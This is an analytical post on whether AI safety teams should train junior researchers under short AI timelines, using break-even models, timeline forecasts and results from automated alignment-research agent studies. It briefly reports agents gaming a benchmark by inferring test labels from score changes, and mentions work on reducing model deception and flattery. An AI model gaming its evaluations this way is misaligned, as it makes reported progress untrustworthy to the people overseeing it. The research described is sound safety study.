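Lead time is the easiest disadvantage of a new direction to estimate. Suppose a newcomer to an existing agenda needs three months to become useful and then adds 1 unit of progress a year. In a new direction, the same person needs 18 months of preparation and then adds 1.5 units a year. After two years, the existing agenda has gained 1.75 units and the new one 0.75. The new direction catches up only after four years, so a funder who judges both at the end of a two-year grant will favour the existing agenda even if the new one would produce more in the long run.

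Feedback is also weak at first, because a new direction has few established tests and hardly anyone qualified to criticise the work. Suppose a direction has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound one would succeed at a random time, after 30 years on average. Five years without success would lower the chance that it is sound only to 46%. If a sound direction would also produce its first checkable result after three years on average, five years without one would lower the chance to 16%. A funder should therefore ask a founder for early results that could come out badly, and agree in advance on what would end the project.

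The biggest loss to the existing agenda may be supervision. The person best able to start a new direction is often already supervising others. If five researchers can't work without that person, the existing agenda loses their output as well as the founder's until someone else takes over. On an agenda of 100 people with λ = 0.5, losing the five reduces progress by about as much as two or three average researchers contribute, because the rest can cover part of their work. On an agenda of ten, it could stop half the work. The loss is much smaller if the founder already works alone or has a deputy ready to take over the team.

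## Whether to add junior researchers when timelines are short

A new direction that needs 18 months of preparation may never produce useful results if AI takes over most research within two years. Quick results are therefore more valuable when timelines are short, and they usually come from another experiment on an existing agenda. For this reason, the forum commenter who doubted the value of extra iterators made an exception for short timelines.

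A junior researcher still needs regular supervision to choose and carry out useful research, so hiring one rarely brings quick results. Training takes months, and it takes longer still for the junior's work to make up for the research time the supervisor lost. If AI can do that work soon after the training ends, the supervisor has given up that time for almost nothing. Short timelines therefore favor adding someone who is already productive over adding a junior researcher.

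### When a junior breaks even

It helps to count everything in senior-years, where one senior-year is the progress an experienced researcher makes in a year:

net gain = output after training × time left after training − supervisor time spent

The relevant timeline ends when AI can do the junior's work. Suppose training takes nine months and 15% of a senior's time, and the junior then works at half a senior's rate. Training uses about 0.11 senior-years (0.15 × 0.75). If AI takes over one year after the junior starts, the junior does only three months of useful work, producing 0.125 senior-years (0.5 × 0.25). The net gain is about 0.01 senior-years, or three working days. If AI takes over after three years, the junior produces 1.125 senior-years, and the net gain is about 1 senior-year.

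The result depends heavily on how long training takes:

| Training time | AI takes over after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.34 |
| 9 months | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 18 months | −0.15 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 1.53 |

With one year left, a junior who needs three months of training is a decent investment, and one who needs 18 months is a small loss. The model is crude because it leaves out the useful work juniors do while they learn, the help they need afterwards and their continued improvement.

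Crowding reduces the gain from adding a junior more than it delays the date when the junior breaks even. On an agenda with λ = 0.5, an extra person's work is worth half the average, and so is the research time the supervisor gives up. The three-year gain therefore falls from 1.01 to 0.51 senior-years, while the break-even point stays just under 12 months. The break-even point comes later if the supervisor's time is unusually valuable, for example because the supervisor would otherwise have started a new line of experiments. If crowding halves the value of the junior's work but not of the supervisor's time, the junior breaks even after about 14 months.

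The junior researcher's alternative work matters more. If that work is worth 0.2 senior-years a year, the field takes nearly 20 months to break even.

### What current forecasts imply

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In September 2026, he was still comfortable with a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November, his provisional estimate was a 65% chance before 2028, Digg reported.

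The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much harder test, in which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster, from a group with strong forecasting records, expected it in 2047.

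Forecasters at the AI Futures Project chose a milestone closer to the hiring decision, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029. They revised their forecasts mainly because METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of the first milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

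The record of recent forecasts is a reason to give the slower ones less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, experts also underestimated it, and AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But accuracy over 18 months is limited evidence about who will be right about 2040.

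A funder can average the net gain over each forecast instead of choosing one date. The following table is for a junior who starts in January 2027 and needs nine months of training. It counts at most five years of work and spreads each probability evenly over the period it covers. Legg's and Lifland and colleagues' figures cover only 2027, so the calculation spreads the remaining probability evenly over 2028 to 2031. The last column subtracts 0.2 senior-years for each year the junior could have spent elsewhere.

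| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2027 | Average net gain | After subtracting work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 65% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% | 0.32–0.64 | 0.04–0.21 |
| Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* | 25% | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | About 1.5% | 1.92 | 0.96 |

Astral Codex Ten's forecast is for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 50% chance by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

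Even on Legg's forecast the average gain is positive, because the team loses at most 0.11 senior-years of supervision if AI arrives in 2027, while five years of work would add about 2. If AI otherwise arrives in 2028 to 2031, the average turns negative only if the chance of arrival in 2027 exceeds about 95%. If the junior has useful work elsewhere, the threshold drops to about 73%, not far above Legg's estimate.

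A funder may also think safety work in 2027 matters far more if AI arrives that year. Giving the 2027 losses five times the weight lowers the average gain under Legg's forecast from 0.32 to 0.18.

These calculations go out of date quickly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in two or three, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide). A training programme that based its intake size on the first estimate should recalculate before its next round.

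A team lead deciding whether to add a junior researcher needs to know when AI will be able to do that person's job, and AGI forecasts don't give that date. AI may already be able to tune methods against an existing benchmark, but it might not be able to study problems where even experts struggle to recognise a good answer until well after minimal AGI.

### How quickly newcomers become useful

Nine months is a guess, and the real figure varies a lot with the person's background. In a forum discussion from when the field had about 300 people, one participant argued that others overestimated how long it takes to gain enough experience. The participant said that a few people had contributed something useful in their first year, and that several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. But the participant acknowledged that the fast starters generally already knew machine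 learning.

AI safety researchers also count as experienced quite early. An Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), recruited 28 "experienced" researchers who had spent an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. All had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the problems in the study.

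Some people in training programmes have produced results faster. Chen did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and MATS fellows worked on one of the main papers to question sparse autoencoders. But these programmes select people who already have most of the skills, so we can't use their results to estimate how long an average applicant would take. A paper also doesn't prove that its author can work alone.

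AI tools may shorten part of the training. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a 16-year-old used a custom AI pipeline on a laptop to help solve open problems in combinatorics. But mathematicians can often check such a result conclusively, which is much harder to do for a claim that a model is safe. The hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed in late 2025 found that experienced engineers got far more from AI agents than juniors did, because juniors tended to accept badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years.

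Three months of training seems plausible for someone who has already done machine learning research and joins a well-organised project. Someone who must learn both machine learning and how to choose experiments could easily need 18 months or more. A lead should therefore estimate the training time for each candidate separately.

### AI agents as added headcount

A team can now add AI agents as well as people, and agents can make a lot of progress on a suitable problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels.

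Each agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, worked in its own isolated environment, ran experiments and shared findings and code with the others. Together they worked 800 hours over five days, at about $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed different starting points. They gave each agent in one team of nine its own loosely worded research direction, and gave another team none. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without directions soon settled on the same few approaches, such as training a model on its own labels. Precise instructions didn't work as well as loose ones. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many were too similar to each other, and others sounded good but failed.

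The best score overstates practical progress. One of the leading methods produced no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it with Anthropic's production training system. Agents also found ways to cheat, such as working out the correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score changed.

In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, teams of five agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users. An agent proposed a training method, tested it on a small model for about 30 minutes and then used the scores to choose its next attempt. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, but couldn't test and improve it. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea.

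This comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, while each person had one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and people closed 20%, but those figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

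Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help. Results were similar in the 30 trials that began with a human idea and the 30 in which agents chose their own. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. One possible reason is that these ideas were specific proposals, whereas the directions that helped in Wen and colleagues' study were loose. The agents in the later study also began with a shared survey of the literature and used a newer model, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

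For problems with a reliable score, agents already do much of a junior iterator's work. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the model, compared with $150 for a human researcher, though the agent also needed a GPU for its experiments. A junior hired for the same work would have almost no time left to make the training worthwhile. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving to designing tests that agents can improve against without exploiting flaws. A junior who can help build those tests would be much more useful, but it takes judgment to notice that a model has passed a test for the wrong reason.

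### The penalty for working in parallel

Neither Anthropic study measured how much a tenth or hundredth agent adds. The best figures come from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 12 automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and writing formal proofs. None of the tasks was an alignment problem. When agents worked independently and only the best attempt counted, 50 agents achieved 81 to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved.

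Their explanation is statistical. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is roughly:

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

This approximation works best when N is large. The exact values are 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for the best of ten attempts, 2.25 for the best of 50 and 2.51 for the best of 100. The second 50 agents therefore add only about a tenth of the total gain over a single attempt.

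Between 50 and 100 agents, the measured results correspond to a λ of roughly 0 to 0.3. That is lower than the starting guess of 0.5 for a human agenda, but the agents' situation was more extreme because they all used the same model on the same problem and only the best attempt counted. People on an agenda can work on different problems and all contribute.

Wang and colleagues found that working together helped agents up to a point. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where that size was tested. Growing a single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four. This looks like negative returns, although they ran very large teams only a few times and the shared forum didn't list every post for teams that large. Agents in small teams copied good solutions quickly, but in large teams this copying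 probably made them settle on one approach too soon.

Putting one agent in charge made the teams worse on three tasks, because the others had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through that agent. This suggests that a lead who supervises several juniors shouldn't make every finding pass through one person. It is hardly evidence against human managers, since they can let their staff talk to each other.

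Other experiments found similar limits. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents improved the average best score on one task by 21% over a single agent but brought no gain on another, and progress still levelled off when the agents could communicate. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents converged on one set of training data. Giving agents different jobs can reduce the problem. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience produced GPU code that was 1.9 to 27.5% faster than the code from independent agents.

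Agents make a junior hire less valuable if that person would make the same sort of attempts the agents do. On a team that already runs 100 agents on a scored problem, such a hire adds about as much as one more agent. A hire who brings a different approach or finds a fault in the score could still add a lot.

### Whether people trained now will direct AI later

Training juniors might still be worthwhile if AI makes them more productive instead of replacing them. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two simple pictures, which we can write as:

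- additive: progress = human work + AI work
- multiplicative: progress = human understanding × AI work

Suppose people contribute 10 units of progress and AI contributes 90. If the two contributions add, a 10% increase in the human contribution raises total progress by 1%. If human understanding instead multiplies the AI's contribution, a 10% increase in understanding raises total progress by 10%, because people who understand a problem better can better direct and judge all of the AI's work on it.

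The multiplicative picture fits what MATS heard about experienced engineers using AI tools, and an example from mathematics offers some support too. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but VentureBeat reported that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the results.

The additive picture looks better for problems with a clear score, where Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from human ideas. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste (judging which experiments are promising), also on tasks with answers that people could verify. We know much less about research taste when nobody can check the answer for years.

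One person replied to the multiplicative argument that a shortage of human supervisors wouldn't last long, and that people should work on ways to oversee AI safely, such as monitoring and control, because that would let them use stronger models on every problem. The post's author objected that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to know when a stronger model has become safe to use. Both views give juniors a reason to learn to check AI's work, which helps with studying a problem and with overseeing the AI that studies it.

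How long people will direct AI research also matters. Suppose a trained junior using agents could make as much progress in a year as a senior researcher makes today in two. Six months at that pace would produce as much as two years at half a senior's current pace. But a junior who finished training after those six months would contribute none of that progress.

The sceptical view, as one forum author put it, is that there won't be many jobs managing fleets of AI researchers and that novices shouldn't get them. If an AI system that can solve alignment arrived tomorrow, a summer training programme would have little point. The same author accepted that people might usefully work alongside AI for weeks to years, and that short timelines devalue training new researchers more than the research itself.

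### Handing an unfinished agenda to AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even if people have no hope of finishing an agenda in time, a very incomplete version can give future AI something to work from. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. The argument applies especially to theoretical work on agents and decisions, which might take decades without AI's help.

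Several people who replied thought this was too optimistic, because AI companies control most of the computing power and an agenda their leaders don't respect might never get any. Another person answered that several companies have good models and only one has to sell access, so outside researchers could pursue the agenda themselves. That works only while companies keep selling access to their best models and outsiders can afford enough computing power to keep up.

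The strongest objection was that researchers might do more good by working on the safety of current systems, even if half a theory is probably better than none. One critic guessed that short timelines cut the value of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. Another strong objection was that a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Handing the work to AI also requires AI that people can trust to do it honestly, which is part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

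Even if the argument is right, it supports experienced researchers more than juniors. A useful handover states a clear problem, explains why earlier attempts failed and gives a way to recognise a solution. A novice would struggle to write such a handover alone. A junior could still help by recording failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish. Wen and colleagues expect such records to save later researchers, human or AI, from repeating the failures.

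### When to add a junior

Adding a junior researcher is worthwhile when training takes about three months, a supervisor has time to spare and the work is hard for AI to do alone. Someone with machine learning experience who joins a team building tests for deception might meet these conditions. Such a hire adds about a third of a senior-year if AI takes over the work after one year, and well over one senior-year if that happens after three. Zvi argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later.

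The case for adding a junior researcher is doubtful when training takes nine months or more, the agenda is crowded and the junior could do useful work elsewhere. The decision then depends mostly on which timeline forecast the funder believes. A short trial is a way to learn more about the candidate without using much of a senior researcher's time. Some organisations told MATS they would like four-week work trials, and at 15% of a senior's time, each trial would take three of the senior's working days.

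Adding a junior researcher does harm when the supervisors are already fully occupied. Suppose a supervisor guides five people who each work at half a senior's rate and can't work without guidance. Giving 15% of that guidance to a newcomer reduces the team's output by 0.15 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.375 senior-years per year, or 0.28 senior-years over nine months of training. The newcomer then needs about 16 months to make up for the lost work instead of 12, and never does if they still need as much guidance after training as the people they took it from.

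AI tools can cause the same harm faster. If a junior uses agents to write ten reports a week, and each takes a senior an hour to check, checking them takes a quarter of the senior's time. The lead should add that junior only if the reports are worth more than the research the senior would otherwise have done.
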